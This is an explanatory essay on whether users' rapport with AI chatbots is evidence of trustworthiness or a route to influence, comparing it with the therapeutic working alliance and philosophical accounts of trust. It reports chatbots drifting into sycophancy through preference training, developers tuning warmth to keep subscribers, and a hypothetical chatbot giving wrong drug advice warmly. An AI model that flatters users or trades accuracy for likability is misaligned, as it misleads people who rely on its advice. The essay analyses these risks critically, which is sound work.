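# Rapport with AI systems: warranted trust or susceptibility to influence

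## The question and its terms

Rapport with an AI system is the ease, warmth and sense of mutual attention that a person feels in conversation with a chatbot. Many users also report a bond, meaning that they like the system, feel that it understands them, and sometimes feel that it cares about them. Psychologists have long studied a similar bond between patients and psychotherapists. It is one part of the working alliance, along with agreement on the goals and tasks of treatment. People commonly take a good bond with a therapist as a reason for confidence. A bond with a chatbot is less clearly a reason for confidence, because the same feeling might simply make a person easier to influence.

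Suppose that Ana and Tom both take an ACE inhibitor for blood pressure and both have a sore knee. Each asks a chatbot whether daily ibuprofen would be safe. The two chatbots are equally kind, and both mention the bad sleep that the user described last week and ask how the knee is affecting work. Ana's chatbot then warns her, correctly, that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, combined with an ACE inhibitor, strain the kidneys. It suggests paracetamol and talking to the pharmacist. Tom's chatbot tells him that ibuprofen is fine. Ana and Tom feel equally understood, and each follows the advice. A researcher who gave them a questionnaire about their bond with the chatbot and checked whether they had followed its advice would record the same results for both.

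Many people now bring personal matters to chatbots. In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), one in ten of the 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 reported using chatbots for emotional support. Surveys that ask broader questions find higher figures. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classes 27 per cent of adult internet users in the United States as "AI companion users", but its definition includes anyone who had used a language model for amusement. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who already use generative AI use it for help with mental health, including coping advice.

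### Rapport, trust, reliance, trustworthiness and persuadability

In *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*, Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990) divided rapport into mutual attention, positivity (friendliness and warmth) and coordination, the sense of being in step with the other person. They treated rapport as a property of the interaction, so a person can be good at building it but cannot have it alone. They proposed that new acquaintances judge rapport mostly by attention and friendliness, while people who know each other well care less about constant pleasantness and more about how smoothly the conversation runs. They also noted that someone can fake interest and warmth and still leave the other person feeling rapport. They thought coordination was harder to fake, because it depends on taking the other's perspective and people have less conscious control over it. That difficulty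 may offer little protection in a text conversation with a system that replies at once and never interrupts. With a chatbot, "mutual" describes how the exchange seems to the user, and the definition does not require the system to feel anything.

Trust is an attitude of the user, a willingness to depend on another party when something is at stake. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) centred their definition on vulnerability, since a person with nothing to lose has no need of trust. They also distinguished trust from predictability, using the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees can predict his reaction, but that does not make them willing to risk bringing him bad news.

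Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's advice, whatever one thinks of the system. The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on machinery. Its best-known statement is in Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of how people work with autopilots, process controllers and similar machines. In their account, beliefs shape an attitude, which is trust. That attitude shapes an intention, which leads to an action, reliance, if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time, the effort of using the machine and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance, so trust guides it but does not fully determine it.

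Trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. A trustworthy adviser is competent, honest and suitably committed to the user's interests in the matter at hand. Mayer and colleagues use a closely related set of qualities (ability, benevolence and integrity) and argue that each can vary without the others. In their example, a mentor who wishes a junior colleague well but does not know who in the company should hear what can do real harm to the colleague's career. Ability is also specific to a domain, so a firm may trust an engineer to do the analysis but not to deal with an important customer. Their model concerns *perceived* ability, benevolence and integrity, because perceptions produce trust. Here, trustworthiness means the real property, in line with *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025), which treats trust as a subjective attitude and trustworthiness as a matter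 of objective characteristics. Likewise, a chatbot's "commitment" to the user's interests refers to how it behaves across many cases and does not imply inner goodwill.

Persuadability is how far a person's beliefs or choices move towards what a source urges, whether or not the source is right. A student convinced by a correct proof and an investor who falls for a fraud have both been persuaded. Persuadability differs from reliance because a person can act on advice without believing it, or believe it and never act on it.

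Each of these can occur without the others. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of reliance without trust. The study interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering, some with deliberate errors. The students doubted AI but used it heavily because it was available at any hour and nobody would judge them for asking. One student, who called it terrible at maths, added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". They trusted teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided consulting them for fear of looking incompetent. These self-reports from eight volunteers show that some people rely on AI despite doubting it, but not how common this is.

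One in five US adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. In a later Pew survey, from June 2026, about half of that age group thought that chatbots hurt people who turn to them when lonely. Those who hold this view may be largely different people from those who get emotional support from chatbots.

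People often trust machines without feeling any rapport with them. Lee and See recount how an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They did not need to feel understood by the system to depend on it. A patient who picks a curt surgeon for her good record also trusts without rapport, but has better reason to.

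People can have rapport with someone untrustworthy, and some fraudsters depend on it. When a fraudster befriends a lonely widower, the widower really does feel at ease and attended to, but he can't judge the fraudster's intentions from those feelings.

A person can also feel rapport and withhold trust. Among the companion users in the Elon University survey, 39 per cent agreed that AI understands them better than most people, and 46 per cent had "complete" or "a lot" of trust in its information and advice. More than a third said that their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much. One respondent wrote that AI does not care about its user but is "good at making me feel like it does". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 people either a standard disclaimer or fuller warnings about the risks of language models. The fuller warnings lowered trust in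 AI for health information by a little under half a standard deviation, yet participants still preferred language models to web search for emotional companionship. Web search offers little companionship, so the result does not show how strong that preference was. It does suggest that people can trust a system less as a source of facts and still find it appealing as a companion.

For this reason, none of these measures can replace another. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier reviews of the field against treating observed dependence as a sign of trustworthiness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person may give a system a high trust score because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice.

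### Two hypotheses

There are two broad accounts of how well Ana's and Tom's feelings indicate that an AI system is trustworthy. The first, the tracking hypothesis, is that a user's bond with a system strengthens or weakens with the system's trustworthiness. Users notice over time whether the advice works and whether the system admits mistakes, and their feelings adjust. If so, Tom's warmth towards his chatbot should fade after a few bad blood-pressure readings, and a bond that had lasted for months would be some evidence of a good adviser.

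The susceptibility hypothesis is that the bond makes people more likely to accept whatever the system says. It would mean that Tom took bad advice partly because he liked the chatbot that gave it, and that Ana would have taken the same advice from her own chatbot.

An experiment could in principle distinguish the tracking hypothesis from the susceptibility hypothesis. The tracking hypothesis predicts that users' bond with a chatbot will change if researchers vary its accuracy and hold its manner fixed. The susceptibility hypothesis predicts that varying the manner at a fixed level of accuracy will change how readily users accept the chatbot's advice, and by as much for bad advice as for good.

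Both could be partly true. A bond might depend on things a user can observe, such as attentiveness and memory for detail, but not on things the user cannot check. Most people cannot check claims about drug interactions, for example; Zhou and colleagues note that those who seek health information often lack the medical knowledge to verify an answer. The bond might also adjust to a system's failings only after some months, in which case it will have made a good deal of bad advice more persuasive in the meantime.

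Influence is also not harmful in itself, since therapy and teaching depend on it. A woman who is afraid of lifts steps into one partly because she likes and believes the therapist who asks her to, and a pupil goes back to a failed proof for a teacher who takes an interest in him. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal observe that writers since early in the twentieth century have expected strong rapport to bring strong interpersonal influence, in settings from hypnosis to patients' compliance with medical treatment. Rapport may well have helped Ana accept the answer she got, if she had been hoping to hear that ibuprofen was safe. But the same rapport would have made her just as likely to accept a wrong answer. Trust avoids this problem, and is warranted, when it exists because the other party is trustworthy and would fall if that party were not.

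### Why psychotherapy is the comparison

Doctors, teachers and friends all form bonds that have some bearing on trust, but psychotherapy is the most useful comparison because it is the helping relationship whose bond researchers have measured most and linked to outcomes. *Psychotherapy Works* reports a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 295 studies, covering more than 30,000 courses of therapy. The alliance between therapist and patient correlated with the outcome of treatment at 0.278, so it accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in how patients fared. The link is modest, but the research behind it is far larger than anything yet available on chatbots.

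Some people now use chatbots for support they might otherwise seek from a therapist. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, studied 24 people who used general-purpose AI for emotional support at least once a week, drawing on two weeks of diaries, chat transcripts and interviews. They suggest the therapeutic alliance as one way to understand the trust these users describe. They also found that the systems' uniformly personal, positive and persuasive language seemed to encourage trust and to discourage users from keeping in mind that they were talking to a machine trained to converse. Both hypotheses could explain why such language encourages trust, but its tendency to make users forget they are talking to a machine is harder to reconcile with a bond based on what the system is.

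The comparison with therapy fails in three ways. People use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support with no professional overseeing the conversation, whereas therapists are licensed and supervised. One AI model talks to millions of people, not the dozens a therapist sees, so any flaw in it reaches all of them. Developers can also tune a model's warmth directly, which no training institute can do with a therapist.

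This tuning can be done directly on a model's internal activations. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) identified a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to relationship-seeking, which includes showing personality, simulated feeling and personal investment in the user. They added or subtracted that direction in measured amounts to produce five versions of the model, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. In their trials with British adults, the versions that sought a relationship scored about ten points higher than those that avoided it on a measure of feeling connected and understood, while ratings of helpfulness hardly differed. Those ratings reflect users' opinions rather than accuracy, so they cannot decide between the hypotheses. The results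 do show that a developer could make users feel more understood without giving them help that they rate any higher.

Ordinary training also shapes a chatbot's manner, though less precisely. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer typically asks people which of several answers they prefer and adjusts the model to make answers of that kind more likely. These raters favour accuracy when they can recognise it, but they also favour answers that are pleasant to read. This can push a model towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of good advice. Kirk and colleagues add that the raters' approval usually comes from brief, isolated exchanges, whereas people use the systems over long periods. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale, and found that scores rose by nearly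 one point a year.

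## When trust is warranted and when a bond is evidence for it

If chatbots become a little warmer each year, more users will probably form bonds with them, whether or not the chatbots become more trustworthy. A bond could still be a reason for trust if it had the right connection with trustworthiness. Philosophers have long disagreed about what that connection is, and they have mostly considered trust in people.

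### Goodwill, interest and well-placed trust

Much of the modern debate goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier noticed that we can go on relying on people whom we have stopped trusting. After a poisoning, shoppers may have to keep buying from the same local shop, and they may count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners. Trust, for Baier, is reliance on another person's goodwill, and it leaves the truster open to betrayal. Immanuel Kant's neighbours treated his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had not been counting on his goodwill. ("Reliance" in this debate covers any way of depending on something, so it is wider than acting on a system's advice.)

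Baier also thought that we usually trust someone *with* something and leave them some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to her, even if she meant well. Similarly, Ana might trust her chatbot to help with a bad mood but have no reason yet to trust its advice about her kidneys.

By Baier's test, a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on qualities in the other that would weaken if the other knew of this reliance. Someone who keeps breaking promises may count on charming the victim into forgiveness, but the charm tends to stop working once the victim realises this. Love and professional pride usually survive the discovery that someone is relying on them. For Tom, the test is whether he would still trust his chatbot after learning that its developer had made it friendly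 to keep subscribers.

Baier listed several limits to her test. It applies to one relationship at a time, and hardly at all to brief encounters. People who do not much mind being exploited may keep trusting after they find out, so a bad relationship can pass. The Elon University respondent felt cared for while knowing that AI does not care, which shows how a feeling can outlast the discovery of what produces it. A good relationship can also fail, because trust is "a fragile plant" that may not survive inspection of its roots. And since the test is a moral one, it does not cover competence, so a devoted friend with mistaken ideas about ACE inhibitors would pass.

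Critics dispute the role of goodwill in trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, some argue that we trust strangers without assuming that they wish us well. Others point out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

In Russell Hardin's account, trust does not require friendly feeling. In a passage from his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness* that the archival research project InterPARES Trust reproduces, he says one person trusts another because she expects him to find it worthwhile to look after her concerns. He wants the relationship to last, so he makes her interests part of his own, which Hardin calls "encapsulated interest". This fits a company that sells chatbot subscriptions rather well, since the company loses money when a dissatisfied user leaves.

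It also inherits a weakness that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a sexist employer. He treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He values the relationship and serves most of their interests, but he can ignore their interest in not being objectified as long as they do not find out. Few people would call him trustworthy. A chatbot company can likewise ignore harms that its users cannot detect. Tom will not cancel his subscription over a wrong answer about ibuprofen if he never learns that it was wrong. A strong bond could make this worse, because the company has less reason to look after a user who is reluctant to leave.

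In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk to a British audience, Onora O'Neill called more trust "a stupid aim" and gave the example of people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and placed their savings with him. She wants people to trust the trustworthy and no one else, which requires evidence of honesty, competence and reliability. She finds it puzzling that so much research measures attitudes of trust without considering whether they are well placed. Such figures help political parties and advertisers, who want to influence the people who hold those attitudes, but are of little use to someone deciding whom to trust. Her complaint applies equally to a survey of how attached users feel to a chatbot.

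### Whether people can trust a machine at all

If trust requires goodwill, it may make no sense to speak of trusting a chatbot. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, many philosophers hold that we merely rely on a chair when we sit on it, rather than trust it, even though we would be hurt if it collapsed. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that gives a wrong answer might disappoint its user but could not betray them.

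In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) reply that people attribute intentions to AI systems, but not to stools, and so can feel betrayed by AI systems. This explains why "reliance" doesn't fully describe what users feel, but it doesn't show that users are right to attribute intentions to these systems.

Their definition of warranted trust holds up better because it does not rely on goodwill. They treat all trust in AI as trust that a system will keep a "contract", a particular behaviour the user expects of it, such as giving correct predictions or not discriminating by race. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A user trusts the system if she believes it is trustworthy in this sense and accepts the risk that it is not. Her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. The contract can include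 conduct we would expect from a well-meaning adviser, such as mentioning a danger the user did not ask about.

The causal condition suggests an experiment close to the one that would test the tracking hypothesis, but measuring trust instead of the bond. Researchers make a system better or worse at its task and measure how much users' trust changes. The more it changes, the more of it was warranted. Jacovi and colleagues contrast this with trust that comes from a polished interface, citing a clinical tool whose interface could raise doctors' confidence without significantly improving their accuracy. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models. But if a user trusts a system because of its interface, making the model worse will not change her trust.

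Their definition does not cover a person who trusts a chatbot because she trusts the company behind it, since her trust is in people. Baier's and Hardin's accounts do cover her, so they remain relevant despite the objection about machines. Tom can ask whether his chatbot's accuracy sustains his confidence in it, and also whether the company has reason to care about harms he will never notice.

### Calibration and vigilance

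Engineers usually describe good trust as calibrated, meaning a person trusts a system about as much as its capabilities deserve. Lee and See call the two ways of getting this wrong misuse, when people rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse, when they reject capabilities that would have helped them. They argue that trust guides reliance most when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully, and few users understand a language model.

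A calibrated level of trust may still be unwarranted. Someone who gives every answer 80 per cent confidence, and happens to use a chatbot that is right 80 per cent of the time, is calibrated on average. But she cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and she might not notice if an update cut its accuracy to 60 per cent. Her trust has no "resolution", Lee and See's term for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

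Some users adjust their trust when they learn that language models make errors. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that these models sometimes produce. Among those who used such models, 31 per cent reported a significant loss of trust because of hallucinations, 20 per cent a minor loss and 49 per cent no change. Those who reported no change had not necessarily failed to adjust, since some had been sceptical from the start. About one in nine said that they varied their trust with what was at stake. But a few learned about hallucinations only from the example in the survey, and one wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me" now felt insecure. That person could not have taken such errors into account when deciding how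 much to trust AI before the survey.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues are more optimistic about how well people notice. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), they argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against accidental and deliberate misinformation. Without these mechanisms, they say, people would gain too little from listening to one another for communication to remain worthwhile. If they are right, the tracking hypothesis looks more plausible, because users would bring these defences to their conversations with chatbots.

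The philosopher Kourken Michaelian questioned the basic claims of this account. Research on lie detection gives some grounds for doubt, since people tend to believe what they hear and are only slightly better than chance at spotting lies. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, replied that hearers' vigilance is largely what keeps speakers honest. On this view, vigilance protects hearers in large part by deterring lies.

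Deterrence is harder to apply to chatbots. A neighbour who misleads people may lose his reputation, but that kind of pressure reaches a chatbot only through its developer, who sees ratings and subscriptions. If users can't detect wrong answers, the pressure will favour pleasant ones, much as raters' preferences do in training. So even if Sperber is right about human conversation, users' vigilance may not keep chatbots honest.

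### The bond as evidence

These accounts explain when trust is well founded, but a user normally cannot observe a chatbot's trustworthiness directly and has to infer it. Her own bond with the system is one possible piece of evidence, but it supports trust only if users are more likely to form such a bond with a trustworthy system than with an untrustworthy one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows by how much. Write T for "the system is trustworthy" and B for "the user has formed a bond with it". Then:

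P(T | B) = P(B | T) × P(T) ÷ [P(B | T) × P(T) + P(B | not T) × P(not T)]

P(T) is the prior, the probability the user would assign before considering the bond, and P(T | B) is the posterior, the probability after considering it.

If 70 of 100 chatbots are trustworthy for medical questions, a user who picks one at random has a 0.70 probability of picking a trustworthy one. If users bond with 60 per cent of trustworthy chatbots and 30 per cent of untrustworthy ones, she would bond with 42 of the 70 and 9 of the 30. Of those 51 chatbots, 42 are trustworthy, so her bond raises the probability that her chatbot is trustworthy to 0.82. The table adds two other pairs of rates. Nobody has measured the real rates, so these numbers only illustrate the reasoning.

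| Bond rate with trustworthy systems | Bond rate with untrustworthy systems | Probability of trustworthiness, given a bond | Probability of trustworthiness, given no bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

If the rates are equal, the bond gives her no evidence about whether to trust the system, however strong it feels. Something like this would happen if all chatbots used much the same warm and personal language, as Volpato and colleagues observed in the systems their participants used. If the rates are 0.5 and 0.7, the bond is evidence against trusting the system, and a user who felt no bond would have more reason to trust it. That could happen if training chatbots to be warmer also made them less accurate, as some experiments have found.

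The prior matters as much as the rates. Hardin (1992), in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, stresses that people must decide whom to trust with whatever knowledge they have, and that early bad experience may leave them with a lower capacity for trust. A user with a prior of 0.20 who applies the rates in the first row reaches only 0.33. She may also need a different prior for each subject, since a chatbot that is excellent at correcting French may be poor at identifying drug interactions.

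People in a long relationship with a chatbot are tempted to count the same evidence many times. Suppose Tom starts out 70% confident that his chatbot is trustworthy, and a friendly conversation is twice as likely with a trustworthy system as with an untrustworthy one. If he has a friendly conversation every evening and counts each one as new evidence, he will be 99% confident after five evenings. But if training has fixed the chatbot's manner, he could have predicted the second evening's friendliness from the first, so he learns almost nothing new from it. He would learn more from advice whose results he could see.

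A polished interface can be evidence that a model is good without making trust in the model warranted. If well-funded developers produce both better interfaces and better models, a person choosing between two unfamiliar systems could sensibly take the interface into account. But trust that rests on the interface is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because it would persist even if the model got worse. Similarly, a bond might help Ana choose a decent chatbot in January but not help her notice when an update in June makes its medical answers worse.

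### Why cheap warmth loses its value

Between people, warmth may well come more often from those who deserve trust, because it takes time and effort. A friend who sits with you for three hours in a hospital waiting room can't give that afternoon to anyone else, and someone who cared little about you would be less willing to give it up. Economists call this a costly signal. It is informative only if sending it is less worthwhile for untrustworthy people than for trustworthy ones. Fraudsters can defeat it when they expect to gain enough to justify the effort, as when a man spends months making attentive phone calls to a widower whose life savings he expects to take.

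A friend's attention is some reason to trust them, because it takes time they could have spent on something else. A chatbot that asks about last week's bad sleep gives up no such time, and it can be equally attentive to a million other people that evening. Its developer pays a tiny amount for the computing, whether the medical advice that follows is right or wrong. So the chatbot's attention gives little reason to trust its advice, although it may feel the same as a friend's.

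A signal that is easy to produce can still be informative as long as nobody is trying to produce it. The developers of the untrustworthy systems in the first row of the table might discover that warm chatbots keep their users longer, and adjust their models until users bond with 60 per cent of them instead of 30 per cent. The probability that a system is trustworthy, given a bond, would then fall from 0.82 to 0.70, although no system had become less trustworthy. Users who learned to interpret bonds before the change would still believe it was 0.82. Developers of untrustworthy systems may have more reason to make this adjustment, since they have less accuracy to offer.

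Some signals stay useful even when developers optimise for them. If a developer could raise a model's score on a medical test only by making the model better at medicine, trying to raise the score would benefit users. But developers can make a model warmer without improving its medical ability. Evidence of competence still needs some care. In her 2012 BBC talk *Trustworthiness Before Trust*, O'Neill warned that "masters of spin and PR" may be massaging the evidence people have to judge from.

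Unwelcome advice may be better evidence than warmth that a chatbot deserves trust. When Ana hopes to hear that ibuprofen is safe and her chatbot says it isn't, the developer risks a bad rating or a lost customer. A developer who cared only about approval would be less willing to take that risk. But developers could also train a model to sound blunt, so Ana should give weight to the chatbot's disagreement only where its objections prove correct more often than chance.

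### Two hard cases

A user may trust a warm and accurate chatbot only for its warmth, and Ana may be such a user. If she is, her trust is unwarranted by the causal definition, although the advice was correct, because she would trust the chatbot just as much if its answers were wrong. Jacovi and colleagues accept this result, and say that such trust is unwarranted but will not be betrayed.

"Warranted" can mean two things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes. Trust is well-grounded if the trusted party is trustworthy, and justified if it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence. Ana's trust is well-grounded because she chose a good adviser. Whether it is also justified depends on whether warmth is evidence of accuracy among the chatbots she might have met. Either way, if her chatbot got worse but kept its manner, she would be in Tom's position without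 knowing it.

Whether Ana's trust is warranted also depends on what she trusts the chatbot to do. If she wants company on a bad evening, being kind and attentive is a large part of doing that job well, so trust based on the chatbot's manner is warranted to that extent. Her mistake is extending that trust to her medication. In *Trust*, a later series of lectures, Baier describes trust as having its own "feel" as well as involving a belief in the other's goodwill and competence. Ana has that feeling and has treated it as a substitute for the belief that the chatbot is competent.

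A pharmacist may have no bond with the terse program she uses to check drug interactions, but trust it because its alerts have been correct for four years. On Baier's account, she may only be relying on it rather than trusting it. Jacovi and colleagues would call this extrinsic trust, which comes from a system's observed behaviour, like trust in a doctor known for a long history of correct diagnoses. Such trust can be warranted if the record comes from cases like those she now faces. Four years of correct alerts for adults on common drugs would be weaker evidence that the program is reliable for a newborn with kidney disease.

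A cold manner is not a safeguard by itself. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found that the most persuasive of their four assistants was the neutral one, which did not tailor its explanations to the user. A good record can also mislead once it is out of date. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* kept trusting their navigation system after it had malfunctioned. The pharmacist's trust stays warranted only if she would find out when the program began to fail, so someone has to keep checking its alerts after the four good years.

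## How a working alliance forms, ruptures and is repaired

Unlike the pharmacist, who can compare four years of alerts with what happened to her patients, someone starting psychotherapy has no record to check. For the first few weeks, much of what he can judge is how well he and the therapist work together. Most measures of this working alliance draw on a definition by Edward Bordin, who wanted one concept that would fit the dozens of competing schools of therapy.

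### Goals, tasks and bond

*The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (Bordin, 1979) divides the alliance into goals, tasks and a bond. Bordin took the idea from psychoanalysis but thought it applied wherever one person seeks change and another offers to help, as in teaching.

The woman who is afraid of lifts might agree with her therapist that the goal is to reach her office on the ninth floor. Psychoanalysts have the wider aim of changing lasting patterns of thought and feeling, while behaviour therapists usually work on particular acts. Circumstances also limit which goals a patient can agree to. Bordin pointed out that someone who is malnourished or in danger from other people can't be expected to care much about changing himself.

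The tasks are what the two people do to reach the goal, such as standing in an open lift for five minutes and later riding up one floor. Bordin was convinced that a task works better the more vividly the therapist connects it with the patient's own sense of what is wrong. If the woman can't see what an open lift on the ground floor has to do with her office, she may do the exercise half-heartedly or skip it.

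Bonds differ in kind as well as strength. A therapist who gives a patient a form for recording assertive and submissive acts develops one kind of bond, and a therapist who talks about her own feelings develops another, which is not necessarily stronger. Bordin also expected liking each other to matter more to two people who will meet three times a week for years than to two who will part within three months.

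He argued that the strength of an alliance matters more than its kind, and that strength depends on how well the patient and therapist suit what the therapy demands of them. He admitted that in 1979 there was little direct evidence for this, all of it from psychoanalytic therapy.

### Measuring the alliance

The most widely used measure is the Working Alliance Inventory, which Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg based on Bordin's definition. According to *Therapeutic Alliance and Treatment Outcome in Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, the full version has 36 statements, twelve for each part of the alliance. A patient rates how true it is that he and the therapist are working towards goals they both accept (goal), that they agree on what he has to do to improve his situation (task), and that the therapist appreciates him (bond). A short version has twelve statements.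 *Trust and respect in the patient-clinician relationship* reproduces one of its bond statements, that the therapist cares about the patient even when he does things the therapist disapproves of.

Therapists rate parallel statements about the client. The clinician form of the *Working Alliance Inventory* distributed by CASAA, an addiction research centre, also asks them to rate whether they and the client have different ideas about what the client's problems are, and agreement counts against the alliance. Another statement is that the way they are working on the problem is correct. A high rating on that statement shows that the therapist believes in the method, but she may be mistaken.

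Researchers disagree about how separate the three parts are. In *Structural and Convergent Properties of Structured Assessment of Protective Factors (SAPROF) Ratings*, a study of 317 men in treatment for sexual offending, goal and task scores correlated at 0.86, so men who reported agreement on one usually reported agreement on the other. The bond was somewhat more distinct, correlating at 0.74 with goals and 0.70 with tasks. *Patients' perspective on the therapeutic relationship and session quality*, a study of 700 patients, also concluded that the bond is distinct enough from goals and tasks to be treated separately. Researchers therefore have some reason to look at the bond score by itself when they want to know how a patient feels about a therapist, rather than what the two have agreed to do.

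Alliance ratings also depend on who gives them. *A meta-analysis of client-therapist perspectives on the therapeutic alliance* (Igra, Lavidor and colleagues, 2020) pooled 22 studies of people with schizophrenia, personality disorders or substance misuse. Clients rated the alliance 0.46 standard deviations higher than their therapists did. The gap was 0.37 on the Working Alliance Inventory and close to zero on a scale designed for community psychiatric care. Therapists may be comparing each client with their other clients, while clients may be comparing their therapist with health staff who treated them badly. An earlier team had suggested that people who receive free or cheap therapy rate it highly out of gratitude or fear of offending the therapist.

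Therapists' ratings of the alliance can't replace clients' ratings. In *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health*, therapists who generally reported strong alliances were no more likely than other therapists to have clients who reported strong alliances; the correlation was −0.01.

A third option is to have trained observers rate the alliance from recordings or transcripts. Raue, Castonguay and Goldfried (1993) note that observers can rate archived sessions long after the therapy has ended, and that a good observer-rated alliance early in therapy predicts a successful outcome. Observers have no reason to be polite, but they must infer the patient's feelings from what he says and does.

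### From first expectations to a settled alliance

An alliance begins to form before the first meeting. By the time patients see a therapist, they have usually talked to a doctor, a relative or another helper, and Bordin thought these conversations begin to shape the goals they will accept. He also cites a 1973 thesis by E. R. Ryan, which found that patients who arrived more hopeful, and those whose early memories suggested more mature relationships, had stronger alliances at the start.

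In the 1960s some researchers tried to raise patients' expectations artificially, such as by presenting the therapist as a person of high status or great expertise. That could increase a patient's trust without making the therapist any more trustworthy. Bordin was more interested in how patient and therapist reach agreement. He cited work by Jerome Frank's group at Johns Hopkins University, which found that it helped to prepare patients so that they and their therapists expected the same goals and tasks.

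In the first sessions the therapist finds out what the patient wants, proposes a way of working and explains the reasons for it. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, 2011) says that this explanation can play an important part in developing the alliance. Sometimes the therapist has to start with the patient's own priorities. Bordin described social workers who succeeded in giving psychodynamic therapy to very poor patients. He suspected they succeeded because they were first willing to help with food, money and other basic needs. In Germany, patient and therapist can have up to six trial sessions to decide whether they suit each other before regular treatment begins.

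There is more advice than evidence on how therapists can build a good early alliance. Safran and colleagues cite a study in which patients and therapists both rated the alliance higher when the therapists had structured supervision that dealt with the alliance than when they had ordinary supervision. *Interpersonal Problems and Their Impact on Alliance Ruptures in Psychotherapy* (Iovoli, Baranowski and colleagues, 2025) reviews research by Donald Kiesler and Lisa Watkins, who found that when patients were somewhat hostile, early alliances were stronger if the therapist's manner complemented the patient's, as when one takes charge and the other yields. Kiesler and Watkins suggested that therapists may help the alliance form by adapting to the patient's style at first. If so, a good early alliance is partly a sign that the therapist has been accommodating.

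### The person who bonds easily

Some patients form good alliances with almost any therapist. *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture* (Zilcha-Mano and Muran, 2024) calls this the trait-like part of the alliance, a fairly stable difference between people in how well they form satisfying relationships. It separates this from the state-like part, which is change within one patient's alliance over time.

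Suppose Maria usually rates her alliance at 6 out of 7 and Paul usually rates his at 4. One week Maria gives 5 and Paul gives 4.5. Maria's score is still higher than Paul's, but her alliance has weakened and his has improved. A researcher who compared only their scores for that week would miss both changes.

The same distinction affects what a therapist can learn from research. If patients with strong alliances do better on average, one reason may be that people who get on well with others also tend to recover well. *Not Just Nonspecific Factors* reports that patients with good relationship skills do improve more in treatment, but argues that this stable component of the alliance isn't enough to cause change by itself. *Proof of Concept of the Contribution of the Interaction* explains that a difference between patients doesn't show that improving the alliance with a particular patient will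 help him. For that, a therapist needs evidence that patients improve after their own alliance rises above its usual level.

Attachment style, a person's habitual way of relating to people close to them, is one plausible source of the stable component. Psychologists usually measure attachment anxiety, which is roughly a fear of rejection or abandonment, and attachment avoidance, a discomfort with closeness. *An updated meta-analysis of the relation between adult attachment style* (2024) pooled 33 studies of each and found that clients' ratings of the alliance correlated at −0.09 with anxiety and −0.13 with avoidance. Insecure clients tend to report weaker alliances, but anxiety accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings and avoidance for less than 2 per cent, so an avoidant client may well form a strong alliance.

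The trait-like part of a bond is weak evidence that a helper is trustworthy. If a person bonds with nearly everyone, her bond with a particular helper is almost no evidence about that helper. A change from how she usually feels would be more informative, if the helper's actions caused it.

### Withdrawal and confrontation

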